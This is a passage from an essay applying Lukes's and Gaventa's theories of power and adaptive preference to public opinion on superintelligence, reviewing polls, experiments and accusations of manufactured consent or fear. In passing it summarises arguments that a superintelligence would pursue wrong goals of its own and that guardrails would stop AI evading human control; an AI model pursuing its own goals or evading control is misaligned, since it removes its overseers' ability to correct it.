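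Elster added a difficulty that applies even to adaptive preferences. Rulers may benefit when their subjects stop wanting things, but that doesn't show that the rulers caused it, since people are quite capable of talking themselves out of grapes. To find power here, a researcher would have to show that somebody put the option out of reach, or made it look that way. (Whether the resident who likes the brown river is wrong about her real interests is a further question.)

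### How defeat becomes habit

People who stay silent for one reason can come to stay silent for another. In *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), the political sociologist John Gaventa asked why the residents of the Clear Fork Valley, on the border between Kentucky and Tennessee, had so rarely rebelled. They were very poor, although the land was rich in minerals, and a British-owned company had bought most of it in the late nineteenth century.

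They had in fact tried. When miners in the area organised and struck in the early 1930s, coal operators and local officials responded with evictions, arrests and armed guards, and the strike collapsed. Gaventa describes what can follow such defeats as a sequence:

1. People challenge the powerful openly and lose.
2. They stop challenging because they expect to lose again, which is a reasonable calculation and an example of an anticipated reaction.
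3. Having stopped, they lose the organisations, the practice and the information that a new challenge would need, and become more likely to accept the account of events that the powerful give.
4. Eventually they forget the calculation, and staying out of politics becomes a habit that their children learn.

"Powerlessness serves to re-enforce powerlessness," Gaventa wrote. People therefore resign themselves first and develop something like adaptive preferences later, with no single moment at which they change their minds.

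Gaventa argued that residents' earlier silence did not mean they were content, because they spoke up when conditions changed. In the 1970s, with some outside help and new local organisations, they began to object to strip mining and to how little tax the landowners paid. If they had come to like things as they were, it's hard to see why a few meetings would have produced complaints so quickly. Critics could answer that the organisers introduced the complaints. Gaventa had worked with residents, which gave him access that a stranger would not have had but also made him a less neutral observer.

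Gaventa's valley is an awkward model for AI. Its residents had lost repeatedly, over decades, to an opponent they could identify. Most people who might object to superintelligence have never tried to stop it, so they can't have been worn down by failing. Gaventa's sequence fits the campaigners better. They have been asking since 2023, and they could learn to stop if their letters, bills and lawsuits keep failing for a few more years.

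### Liking what is likely

Psychologists can change how likely an outcome looks and see whether people like it more, which Gaventa could not do. Shortly before the US presidential election of 2000, Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost gave 288 people information that made a victory for George W. Bush or Al Gore look more or less likely, then asked how desirable each presidency would be. Democrats and Republicans both rated a presidency under the candidate they opposed as more desirable when his victory looked more likely, and one under their own candidate as less desirable when his victory looked less likely. People who supported neither party showed no such pattern.

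In their second experiment, 203 students rated a rise or cut in tuition fees that the researchers presented as more or less likely. Again, the students adjusted their ratings to the odds only when the change was big enough to matter to them. This complicates applying the findings to AI, because someone who rarely thinks about superintelligence has little reason to rationalize its arrival. The people most prone to do so should be those who dread it or long for it.

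Kristin Laurin, Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons (2012) found that people's reactions to a restriction depended on whether it was certain. Their participants read that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. Some were then told that the lower limits were definitely coming, and others that they were very likely to come, with a small chance that they wouldn't. Compared with people who had heard nothing about a new law, those who thought it certain were more favourable to lower limits, while those who thought it only likely were less favourable and seemed to resent the restriction. An experiment about using phones while driving gave a similar pattern.

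If that result carries over to AI, telling people that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does should have the opposite effect from telling them that it is coming unless governments act soon. Campaigners who warn that time is nearly up would provoke resistance to superintelligence, as they presumably intend. The effect is hard to predict when an executive says both that AI is inevitable and that America might lose the race to build it.

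In a 2018 paper, Laurin compared people's attitudes in the days just before and just after three real changes took effect: a San Francisco ban on plastic water bottles, an Ontario ban on smoking in certain public places, and Donald Trump's first presidency. People had known for weeks or months that each change was coming, but they viewed it more favourably once it arrived. Ontario smokers also remembered having done less of their smoking in the places covered by the ban, which suggests they weren't just being polite to the researcher.

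These were shifts along rating scales. Democrats minded a Bush presidency slightly less, but they were still Democrats. Speed limits and inaugurations also have dates and legal texts, while nobody knows when superintelligence might come or exactly what it would be. But Laurin's timing result is a reason for caution about every poll on superintelligence. If people adapt mainly once something exists, polls taken beforehand will overstate how much they will mind it afterwards.

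Expectations can also change what people do without changing what they want. Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes (2020) found that election forecasts expressed as probabilities made people more certain about who would win and less inclined to vote. This is closer to resignation, or to complacency among the leading candidate's supporters, than to a change in preferences.

### The missing AI experiment

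No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied how inevitable AI seemed to participants and measured whether they wanted it, and the closest experiments varied something other than inevitability.

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, gave some of about 500 Americans with management experience an op-ed arguing that nobody can fully rid AI of bias, a view the researchers called "AI fatalism". Reading it made the managers less willing to recommend an AI system for hiring or lending, by 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move an average manager to about the 39th percentile of those who read no op-ed. They also considered lawsuits more likely. The managers did not become more accepting of AI when told its bias was unavoidable, but they could still avoid that bias by not using AI. People who call superintelligence inevitable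 deny that there is a similar choice not to build it.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) presented AI as either "social progress" or a "Pandora's box" in a nationally representative US survey, and measured opinion about developing, funding and banning it. People who read the "social progress" version supported AI more. "Pandora's box" suggests harm as well as something that can't be undone, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of inevitability. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) studied 2,142 Americans but varied whether AI looked good or bad for the environment, not whether it seemed inevitable.

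Advice on how to talk about AI sometimes goes beyond this evidence. FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) warns that people who think AI is intelligent in a human sense are more likely to accept harm as inevitable and to assume that humans can't intervene. This may well be true. The institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes survey experiments with 7,867 US adults in 2022 and 2023, but these tested definitions of AI and explanations of its biases, none of which made AI seem more or less avoidable.

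The experiment needed would not be difficult. Researchers could recruit about 6,000 adults and randomly give each of them one of four articles about superintelligence, all containing the same description of its benefits and dangers. The first would add nothing. The others would add that somebody will build it whatever anyone decides, that somebody will almost certainly build it but governments could still prevent this, or that governments could prevent it fairly easily. The participants would then answer five questions:

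- If your choice settled the matter, would anyone build superintelligence?
- What do you expect to happen?
- Would you sign a public statement of your view, with your name on it?
- What percentage of other people do you think agree with you?
- Would you give an hour to changing the outcome?

Adaptive preference would show up in participants' answers about their own choice, and resignation in their expectations and their unwillingness to give an hour. A gap between the private choice and the signed statement would suggest that participants were falsifying their preferences or misjudging other people's, and the percentages they guessed would help distinguish the two. With 1,500 people per article, the researchers would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in opposition from 64 to 59 per cent. They should ask again a few weeks later, because a change that fades after the survey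 would be weak evidence that preferences had changed.

### What pollsters have asked

Without that experiment, opinion polls are the best available evidence about what people want. Many polls, like the company consultations, are flawed because they don't offer "do not build" as an answer.

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a poll commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence. The institute hired a polling firm to interview 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" that significantly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, and rated a list of its benefits and risks. When asked how it should be developed, 30 per cent said never, and another 34 per cent said only after someone had confirmed that it could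 be controlled and made safe. Only 16 per cent wanted it to proceed through normal business processes or as fast as possible.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, summarised this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The figure apparently counts everyone except the 5 per cent who supported the status quo of unregulated development. It includes people who weren't sure and people content to leave the matter to ordinary business, so the 64 per cent is a better guide.

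The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports how voters rank the options, which is less common. The institute, which researches public opinion on advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely US voters from online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. Respondents compared three policies in pairs: mandatory safety standards, a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, and no regulation.

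| Pair | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Standards against a ban | 66 to 21 | 13 |
| A ban against no regulation | 63 to 17 | 20 |
| Standards against no regulation | 78 to 8 | 14 |

A journalist could truthfully report that 63 per cent of voters want a ban or that only 21 per cent do, because most of these voters put standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. Leaving out the ban wouldn't change the winner, as with the first imaginary electorate in the voting models. An American legislature that never voted on a ban would therefore still give most voters the policy they want, provided that it passed the standards. If it passed nothing, most voters would have preferred the ban.

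But the ban in the question would have stopped every system more powerful than those of June 2026, including many that nobody would call superintelligent. In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, which is a conditional answer to whether to build it. People tend to agree with statements that sound sensible and come with no alternative, so 82 per cent is probably too high. The standards option also promised guardrails to stop AI from evading human control, and voters who chose it may have thought it would achieve the same thing as the ban.

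After the companies appealed for restraint in September 2026, several pollsters asked how fast AI development should go. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave US adults four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent said they should stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent said they should slow down. The rest chose another option or had no opinion. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

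*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an Associated Press–NORC poll in which 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slow. Pew's figures in February had been 63, 19 and 2 per cent, with 16 per cent not sure (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, Pew Research Center, 2026). Neither poll question had an option for people who think superintelligence should never arrive. They would presumably answer "too fast", as would people who just want another year of testing.

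Politicians who want a ban can point to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), which appeared about two weeks before Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill. But support for the bill as a whole doesn't show whether people liked the pause or the ban.

A few surveys cover whether to create AI at all. In October 2025 the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults, and 46 per cent disagreed with the statement that humanity should not have the power to create AI. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked the public whether developers should never build AI that has experiences. On a scale from −2 to 2 the average was 0.20, a very slight lean towards "never". An AI with experiences need not be superintelligent, and a superintelligence might have no experiences, so this result doesn't show whether people want superintelligence to be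 built.

### Seven countries and an earlier trend

Nearly all of these respondents were American. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, each person repeatedly chose between two invented proposals whose features the researchers varied at random. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at innovation or safety, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

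Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, a difference about four times as large as that made by either of the other features. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. In China it was too weak to be statistically significant, though respondents there were among the most supportive of regulation in general. Kuran would advise treating the Chinese answers with care, since people may be reluctant to tell a pollster anything that departs from official policy. Respondents in every country were choosing how to regulate AI in workplaces, policing and war, and none of the proposals was to leave any of it unbuilt.

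The most useful series for tracking change over time is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, an American research group, began in 2021. It asks people how far they agree with statements in favour of slowing AI development or banning certain kinds of AI. Respondents can therefore express opposition to building AI, but they are not asked to weigh it against a rival policy. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues analysed about 3,500 responses from 2021 and 2023 and found that Americans had become more opposed to building advanced AI. In 2023, 63 per cent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

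*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that, in the 2023 survey, people who thought AI riskier were more likely to support both slowing it and banning it, and so were people who trusted the government more. People who trusted AI companies were less likely to support either. The link with trust in government may arise because people who expect a government to mishandle a ban see little point in asking for one. That would be resignation, but the survey can't distinguish it from a principled dislike of government power.

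| Survey | Sample and date | Sponsor | Was "do not build" an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, autumn 2025 | Campaigns for a ban | Yes, both "never" and "not until" |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely US voters, June 2026 | Research group on AI policy | Yes, as a temporary ban |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, September 2026 | University | Only "stop until" |
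| AP–NORC | US adults, autumn 2026 | News agency and research centre | No |
| Pew Research Center | US adults, February 2026 | Research centre | No |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | 14,239 adults in seven countries, December 2025 | Academic study | No |
| AIMS | About 3,500 US responses, 2021 and 2023 | Research group on digital minds | Yes, as a ban to agree or disagree with |

### Are the answers made up?

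People will give opinions on things they have never considered. In an experiment from around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area about a fictitious Public Affairs Act of 1975, and about a third of them offered a view. Superintelligence is a real topic, but most people have never had to decide what they think about it, and a pollster's two-sentence description may be the first they have read.

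Some evidence supports this suspicion. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of such research, warns that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame the question, whom they sample and when. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) cites a 2018 survey in which half of Americans didn't know, or wouldn't say, who should decide how AI systems are designed. The Future of Life Institute's respondents had also just read that many researchers expect superhuman AI to follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which could frighten someone new to the subject.

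If people were guessing, though, offering a "not sure" answer should have shrunk the majority. Pew offered that answer and 16 per cent chose it, but the share who thought AI was moving too quickly was almost the same as in the AP–NORC poll, where nearly everyone gave an opinion. This is only a rough check, because the surveys took place about seven months apart and used different methods. A stable ranking of three options would produce the changes in support for a ban in the AI Policy Institute's survey, so those changes need not mean that people were inconsistent.

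The objection that people make up their answers therefore seems much stronger against precise figures than against the general direction of opinion. It is reasonable to conclude that most Americans want more caution than they think they are getting. I am much less certain that 30 per cent of them really believe nobody should ever build superintelligence, and a week of argument might raise or lower that figure a lot.

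### Opposed, and expecting it anyway

Polls suggest that talk of inevitability has not made the public want superintelligence. After more than three years of such talk, majorities favour restraint, and public opinion of AI isn't improving. Gallup (2026) found that 27 per cent of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down slightly from 31 per cent in 2025 after two years of improvement. Growing familiarity with AI hasn't obviously improved opinion either. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 51 per cent had used AI to research something they were curious about, up from 37 per cent a year earlier. By September, 53 per cent thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March.

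This is good evidence against any claim that preference shaping has succeeded, but it doesn't show that nobody's preferences have shifted. Opposition might have been higher without talk of inevitability. Some executives who called AI inevitable also called it dangerous, and the two messages may have moved opinion in opposite directions, but a national poll can't separate their effects.

The Future of Life Institute's survey allows a slightly finer test, because it also asked what people expected. Two-thirds, 67 per cent, thought that somebody would develop superhuman AI, while 23 per cent thought that something would prevent it, either the government or the limits of the technology. If expecting a thing makes people like it, those who most expect superhuman AI should object to it least. The institute sorted respondents by how much they knew about what AI can already do, and found the opposite:

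| Knowledge of current AI | Expect superhuman AI | Want it never, or only once shown to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 72% |
| Moderate | 66% | 64% |
| Low | 54% | 49% |

Knowledge may cause both the expectation and the objection, so this can't rule out that some people within each group have adapted their preferences to what they expect. But it does make it hard to argue that the public has accepted the inevitability claim and come to like the prospect.

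Resignation fits the figures better. If 64 per cent want superhuman AI never or only once it is safe, and 67 per cent expect it, at least 31 per cent must be in both groups, because the two shares add up to 131 per cent. In a 2025 Pew survey about ordinary AI, about six in ten Americans similarly felt they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, and about as many wanted more control.

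The question's low political profile could also be a sign of resignation, but it is weaker evidence of resignation than low expectations are. Large majorities tell pollsters that they are worried about AI, yet it decided few races in the November 2026 midterms. But people also neglect issues they think they can win when they care more about other things, such as rent. In the AP–NORC poll, about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Candidates gave them plenty to vote on about jobs, and AI still decided few races.

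Even the low expectations don't settle whether people are resigned. The institute asked whether somebody *will* build superhuman AI, and a person can expect this while believing that governments *could* prevent it if they tried. Such a person may be angry rather than resigned. No published poll seems to ask plainly whether governments could stop superintelligence if they chose to. Someone who wants it only once it is safe may also expect it to be built only then, and so have nothing to be resigned about. Of all respondents, 34 per cent either expected prevention or weren't sure, so it is possible that none of the 30 per cent who said "never" expects it to be built. The polling firm has each person's answers to both questions and could count how many of the "never" group think it will happen anyway.

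## Whose interests are at stake, and who may say so

One resident of the tannery town now prefers the river brown. Anyone who says that the tannery exercised power over her, rather than that she simply changed her mind, is claiming that she would want something else without its influence. Lukes's third dimension of power depends on this kind of claim, which critics have attacked more than any other part of the theory. People who argue about AI often make such claims, usually about their opponents.

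### What people would want if they could choose

In 1974 Lukes defined exercising power over others as affecting them in a way that goes against their interests. To apply this definition, we need to know what people's interests are. Lukes thought Dahl's method assumed a liberal answer, that people's interests are whatever policies they support, and Bachrach and Baratz's method assumed a reformist one, which adds the wants that politics ignores. He preferred a radical answer, that people's real interests are what they would prefer "were they able to make the choice", because a social system can produce wants that work against the people who have them.

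The danger is that someone else will declare what those interests are. Suppose a government bans superintelligence although most citizens want it, or permits it although most don't, and says they will be grateful later. Lukes considered two ways to describe this. On the first view, the government exercises power only until the citizens recognise their real interests, and then the power relation ends. Lukes saw that this could provide "a paternalist licence for tyranny". On the second, people have a real interest in running their own lives, so overriding them can't serve their real interests. He saw that this would count nearly all influence as power.

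He leaned towards the first, with a safeguard. The people affected must identify their own interests, "exercising choice under conditions of relative autonomy", and above all independently of whoever has power over them. He gave democratic participation as an example. The government therefore can't treat its confidence that its citizens will be grateful as evidence of their interests until they have had a chance to say so.

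### When the influence lifts

Lukes proposed finding out what people would choose by watching how they behave when the influence on them weakens. He took the idea from Antonio Gramsci, an Italian Marxist imprisoned by the Fascists. Gramsci wrote in prison that subordinate groups may profess other people's beliefs in normal times and act on their own beliefs only occasionally. His example was the Catholic Church, which lost a great many followers when the French Revolution interrupted its contact with them. Lukes added the example of the Czechs, who reacted quickly when their Communist government relaxed its controls in 1968.

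Evidence can also come from normal times, if people take opportunities to escape a position they supposedly accept. Lukes discussed the Indian caste system, which outsiders have often thought was accepted by everyone in it. Lower castes frequently tried to rise by giving up meat and alcohol and adopting the rites of the Brahmins, the highest caste. The system's own doctrine forbade this, which was Lukes's answer to the objection that people who try to rise within a hierarchy accept it. He found clearer evidence in the many Untouchables who converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, religions that proclaimed equality.

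The test is useful but harder to apply than it looks. In 1793 and 1794 the French revolutionaries closed churches and pressed priests to resign, so some of the Church's losses show the new rulers' influence rather than what Catholics would have decided if left alone.

Two occasions in AI have been a little like Gramsci's abnormal times. When OpenAI released former employees from their promise not to criticise it, few publicly opposed building superintelligence. In September 2026, when the heads of leading companies began asking for restraint, the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good was about the same as in March. If the companies' earlier optimism had been holding public worry down, one might have expected that share to jump. But the poll is weak evidence, because it came soon after the appeals and asked about AI in daily life.

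### Bradshaw, Hay and Lukes's second thoughts

Alan Bradshaw, the first critic to publish on Lukes's book, objected in 1976 that no choice is free of influence. Without the tannery, the resident would still be influenced by her parents, neighbours, church and newspaper. A researcher who removes those influences too is imagining her in what Bradshaw called a "ridiculously barren, asocial arena". Ted Benton added in 1981 that the researcher decides which influences to remove, and so is still the one ascribing interests to her. He also doubted that someone with a completely different upbringing would be the same person.

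Colin Hay, a political scientist, complained in 1997 that Lukes had confused finding out who shapes the circumstances in which other people act with judging whether they should. Researchers with different values might agree about the first. Because Lukes defined power as harmful, he could not report that a company had exercised power over a town without also condemning the company, and this moral judgment looked like an empirical finding. Hay also thought the theory was condescending because it cast ordinary people as "ideological dupes" and the academic as someone who could see their true interests from an ivory tower.

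In 2005 Lukes called his old definition "entirely unsatisfactory in several respects". He argued that power is a capacity, which its owner may never use, and that someone can be powerful by advancing other people's interests. He described his subject as domination, one kind of power among several. This answers part of Hay's complaint, since a researcher can call a company powerful without condemning it. Saying that the company dominates people still requires a judgement about their interests, and Lukes continued to hold that disagreements about power "are in part moral and political, and inescapably so".

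Lukes also admitted that he had treated each person as having a single set of interests, when most people have several that conflict. A steelworker in Gary, for example, wanted both clean air and a job. Following Dowding, Lukes suggested that the worker's best interest was to make the two compatible. That would have required pollution controls across the United States, so that no town lost its mill by acting first. Superintelligence produces worse conflicts. A translator whose father has Parkinson's disease may want a cure for him, but she may also want to keep her job and not be part of an experiment that might kill them both. Nobody can say which of these is her real interest without deciding how much each should matter to her.

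Lukes replied to Bradshaw and Benton that there is no official list of real interests for a researcher to find. What counts as a real interest depends on what the researcher is trying to explain, and the researcher has to defend the choice. He cited the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's account of women's groups in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, whose members soon stopped valuing traditions of deference that had once seemed good to them. He accepted that this is good evidence only if nobody else was pressuring the women.

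He kept the phrase "false consciousness", which Marxists had used for workers who failed to see their class interests, but gave it a more modest meaning. He used it to mean the power to mislead people through censorship, through false information, or by persuading them that something they could change is natural. He denied that people subject to this power are dupes. They can know that a standard of beauty is unfair and still diet because they know that employers reward people who meet it. Someone can make this kind of claim and still support people's freedom, as John Stuart Mill did when he argued that Victorian men had trained women to accept subjection.

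Bradshaw was right that no choice is free of all influence, but Lukes only needs to imagine removing one influence at a time. We can sensibly ask what a smoker would have done if the tobacco companies had published what they knew about cancer, without imagining a smoker who grew up outside society. Hay was right that a claim about interests contains a moral judgement, and the remedy is to state that judgement openly so that others can reject it. We can still defend a claim that somebody misled particular people about a particular fact or option, but not the broader claim that a whole public has mistaken its real interest in superintelligence, because well-informed people disagree about what superintelligence would do.

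### Who is supposed to have manufactured what

People on every side of the AI debate say that somebody has manufactured their opponents' support. To prove this, they need to show that someone had the motive and means, changed what people wanted, and did so by misleading them. Funding is evidence only of motive and means. A charity that pays to publicise a true warning is informing people, and so is a company that pays to publicise a real benefit.

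O'Sullivan argues that industry manufactures consent. He says that forecasters have for decades put human-level AI a couple of decades away, which is near enough to justify huge investments now and far enough to postpone accountability. Universities that want industry money, he argues, then set up research centres that lend the forecasts authority. Governments seem to have accepted this message too. *The Stories We Govern By*, by Oldenburg and Papyshev, cites a 2022 study that found that official AI strategies from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable.

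The AI industry certainly has money to spend on politics. O'Sullivan mentions Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI, but most of that paid for developing AI, so the industry's campaign funds are a better measure of its political spending. He also describes how OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and Microsoft and the staff got him back within days. This is good evidence that they had power over the board, but it has little to do with what the public wants.

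*The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) repeats an Axios story that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were planning for a public revolt after an AI catastrophe. According to another account of the story, they expected no regulation to pass now but wanted to influence the rules politicians would turn to afterwards. OpenAI said that its exercises covered many scenarios and treated none as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. The evidence is third-hand, and even if accurate, it describes an attempt to control the agenda rather than to change what people want.

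The charge that the industry manufactures consent is weakest on whether the effort has worked. Most Americans tell pollsters they want AI to slow down, so if the industry set out to manufacture their consent, it has mostly failed. It may have done better with investors and legislators, but nobody has compared what they believed before and after hearing from the companies.

Some critics accuse people who warn about AI of manufacturing fear. Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto describes a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology, conducted under names that include "existential risk". In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening people to get rules that would suit it.

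Politico reported in 2024 that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had given the Future of Life Institute tokens worth roughly $660 million in 2021. That is more than three times the combined total of what Leading the Future had raised by the end of 2025 and what Meta's campaign groups were due to receive, though the institute has had years to spend it and also works on nuclear weapons. In 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, was helping to pay for fellows who advised congressional offices on AI. O'Sullivan, a critic of the industry, agrees that funding has helped spread the idea of superintelligence. He writes that "a well-resourced movement has given it money and access to power", though he gives no figures.

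This charge also has some experimental support. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe became more concerned about catastrophes, at least for the length of the survey.

Knowing who funds the warnings can't settle whether they mislead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants development stopped, publishes its reasoning, so readers can dispute any step. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI won't stop at human ability, that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals of its own, that these would very probably be the wrong goals, and that the expected result is human extinction. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance of extinction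 within 20 years at 10 per cent and on another occasion called the risk more than 50 per cent. These estimates aren't precise, but Hinton left Google in 2023 partly to speak freely about the danger, which suggests he isn't acting as a paid publicist.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, says we can't dismiss people who expect superintelligence soon as charlatans, nice as that would be, because too many well-informed people and good forecasters take the idea seriously. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suspect that the executives now calling for a slowdown may be serving themselves, but still think that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. That is the right way to treat a suspicious motive, because it is a reason to check what someone says, and checking may show that they are right.

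Supporters of building also complain that the people with most to gain from advanced AI may be those it would cure, and that hardly anyone speaks for them. Andreessen, one such supporter, calls markets "how we take care of people we don't know". Crenson's explanation of the delay in Gary, that a benefit spread thinly over many people attracts weak support, backs up this complaint. Patients can organise around a specific treatment. In 1988 people with AIDS protested outside the US Food and Drug Administration to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency sped up its procedures. But no patient can identify a particular cure that a ban on superintelligence would prevent.

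The same reasoning applies to the victims of a future catastrophe, who can't organise either. Supporters also have to show that the cures need superintelligence, since lesser AI may find many of them. But a consultation that invites people who fear AI is incomplete if it leaves out people with incurable diseases, whatever one thinks of Andreessen.

O'Sullivan's main complaint is that talk of superintelligence, hopeful or fearful, draws attention away from harms AI already causes. He points to software that dictates warehouse workers' movements, moderators who watch violent videos for low pay, and police forces that use biased predictions. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, had made a similar argument with better evidence. The promises AI companies made to the White House that summer covered only models more powerful than any then available,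 so they did not apply to products already on sale. He also warned that treating AI as a security matter moves it into forums such as the G7, where civil rights groups and poorer countries are not represented.

Some of O'Sullivan's evidence was already out of date when his essay appeared. His leading American example is an executive order on AI safety that President Biden signed in 2023, which Donald Trump had revoked eleven months before, in January 2025. Hoes and Gilardi tested the general claim. People who read about catastrophes did not become less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, and most participants were more worried about those than about extinction. The experiments covered the public, not officials, whose time is limited. Still, when candidates in the November 2026 midterms discussed AI, they mostly talked about its present effects, which suggests that talk of superintelligence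 has not displaced these in American politics.

The critics have funders as well. The Berggruen Institute, founded by a wealthy investor, publishes the magazine that carried O'Sullivan's essay, and foundations gave $3.7 million to launch the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies AI's present harms. This funding is as weak a guide to whether the critics are right as Buterin's gift is to whether the Future of Life Institute is right. O'Sullivan says that citizens should decide whether to pursue AGI at all. But if everyone stopped talking about superintelligence, as O'Sullivan sometimes seems to want, nobody would raise that question.

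**The debate leaves out one position.** In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) sort opinions into four quadrants by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles that would slow the transformation, such as regulation, habit and the pace at which organisations change. They place many AI chief executives among those who take the power seriously but not the obstacles, because those executives expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. They find it surprising that some of the industry's fiercest critics belong there too, since they also treat the technology as all-powerful and concentrate on slowing it. In the opposite quadrant are people who want to protect existing professions and institutions from AI. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both the technology and the obstacles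 seriously.

Kapoor and colleagues give medicine as an example. Enthusiasts say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly everything, and sceptics answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues would then ask how to make trials faster. This partly answers the complaint that patients go unheard, since patients might gain more from faster trials than from more intelligent AI.

They announced this position along with a new research organisation to develop it, which gave them a reason to call it neglected. They acknowledge that others share it, but they did not count how many people hold each view. Critics can make the same charge against them. Narayanan and Kapoor had published an earlier version in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, and oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that it is popular mainly because people want it to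 be true. That would make belief in it something like an adaptive preference. But oliviahelens offers no evidence about that version's readers, and people also believe comforting things that are correct.

Neither axis of the chart measures whether anyone should build superintelligence. A person could sit anywhere on it and be for or against.

Oldenburg and Papyshev accuse all the main camps of presenting the future as fixed. They compared three texts: *The Problem*, Andreessen's manifesto, and a statement of DAIR's research philosophy. In their reading, the first predicts extinction, the second prosperity through free markets, and the third deeper inequality, and in each the outcome depends on whether society adopts the camp's own remedy. They worry that this narrows the range of policies governments consider. But one text per camp is a small sample, and they say they don't know how such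 ideas reach policymakers.

The word "unless" also weakens their case. A passenger who warns that the car will hit a wall unless the driver brakes isn't a determinist. Bensinger and colleagues say that governments can avert the catastrophe, and DAIR holds that refusing to build a technology can be the right choice. Both leave the question of whether to build more open than someone who says superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does.

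### Information, options and a safe chance to object

Nobody in these disputes can show what the public would want if it were free of influence, because it never will be. It is more practical to examine how people came to state a preference than to ask whether the preference is authentic. Did they have accurate information, including the best case against their view and who paid for what they read? Did they have a real choice of answers, including both "build" and "do not build"? Could they object without losing a job, their savings or their safety? Lukes's concept of relative autonomy supports this approach, since it concerns the conditions of a choice rather than its content.

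People with opposite views can check the answers to these questions. An OpenAI researcher who had to promise silence to keep their equity could not safely object, whatever they privately thought about superintelligence. The participants in Meta's forum had information and time, but no option to reject chatbots. The Future of Life Institute's poll offered "never" as an answer, but the institute commissioned it and campaigns for a ban, so a careful reader would want to see the same questions asked after a description approved by supporters of building advanced AI.

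The Swiss assembly did well on all three counts, and its members still wrote no proposal on whether to build superintelligence. Someone who thinks they should have can try to persuade them, but has little ground for saying that anyone manufactured their priorities. The test is only worth using if people accept it when they dislike the result. Opponents of superintelligence could no longer dismiss a well-run assembly's vote to build it as manufactured consent, nor could supporters dismiss a vote for a ban as manufactured fear.

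Benton's objection still applies, though to a lesser extent, because somebody has to decide how much information is enough and who writes the briefing. An organiser could let each camp write its own case and mark factual errors in the other's, then print the remaining disagreements. That would not remove every bias. Lukes warned that the options people choose among can themselves be loaded, and a resident who grew up beside a brown river may meet all three conditions and still prefer it. The procedural answer is to leave her preference alone, which will not satisfy anyone who is sure she is wrong.

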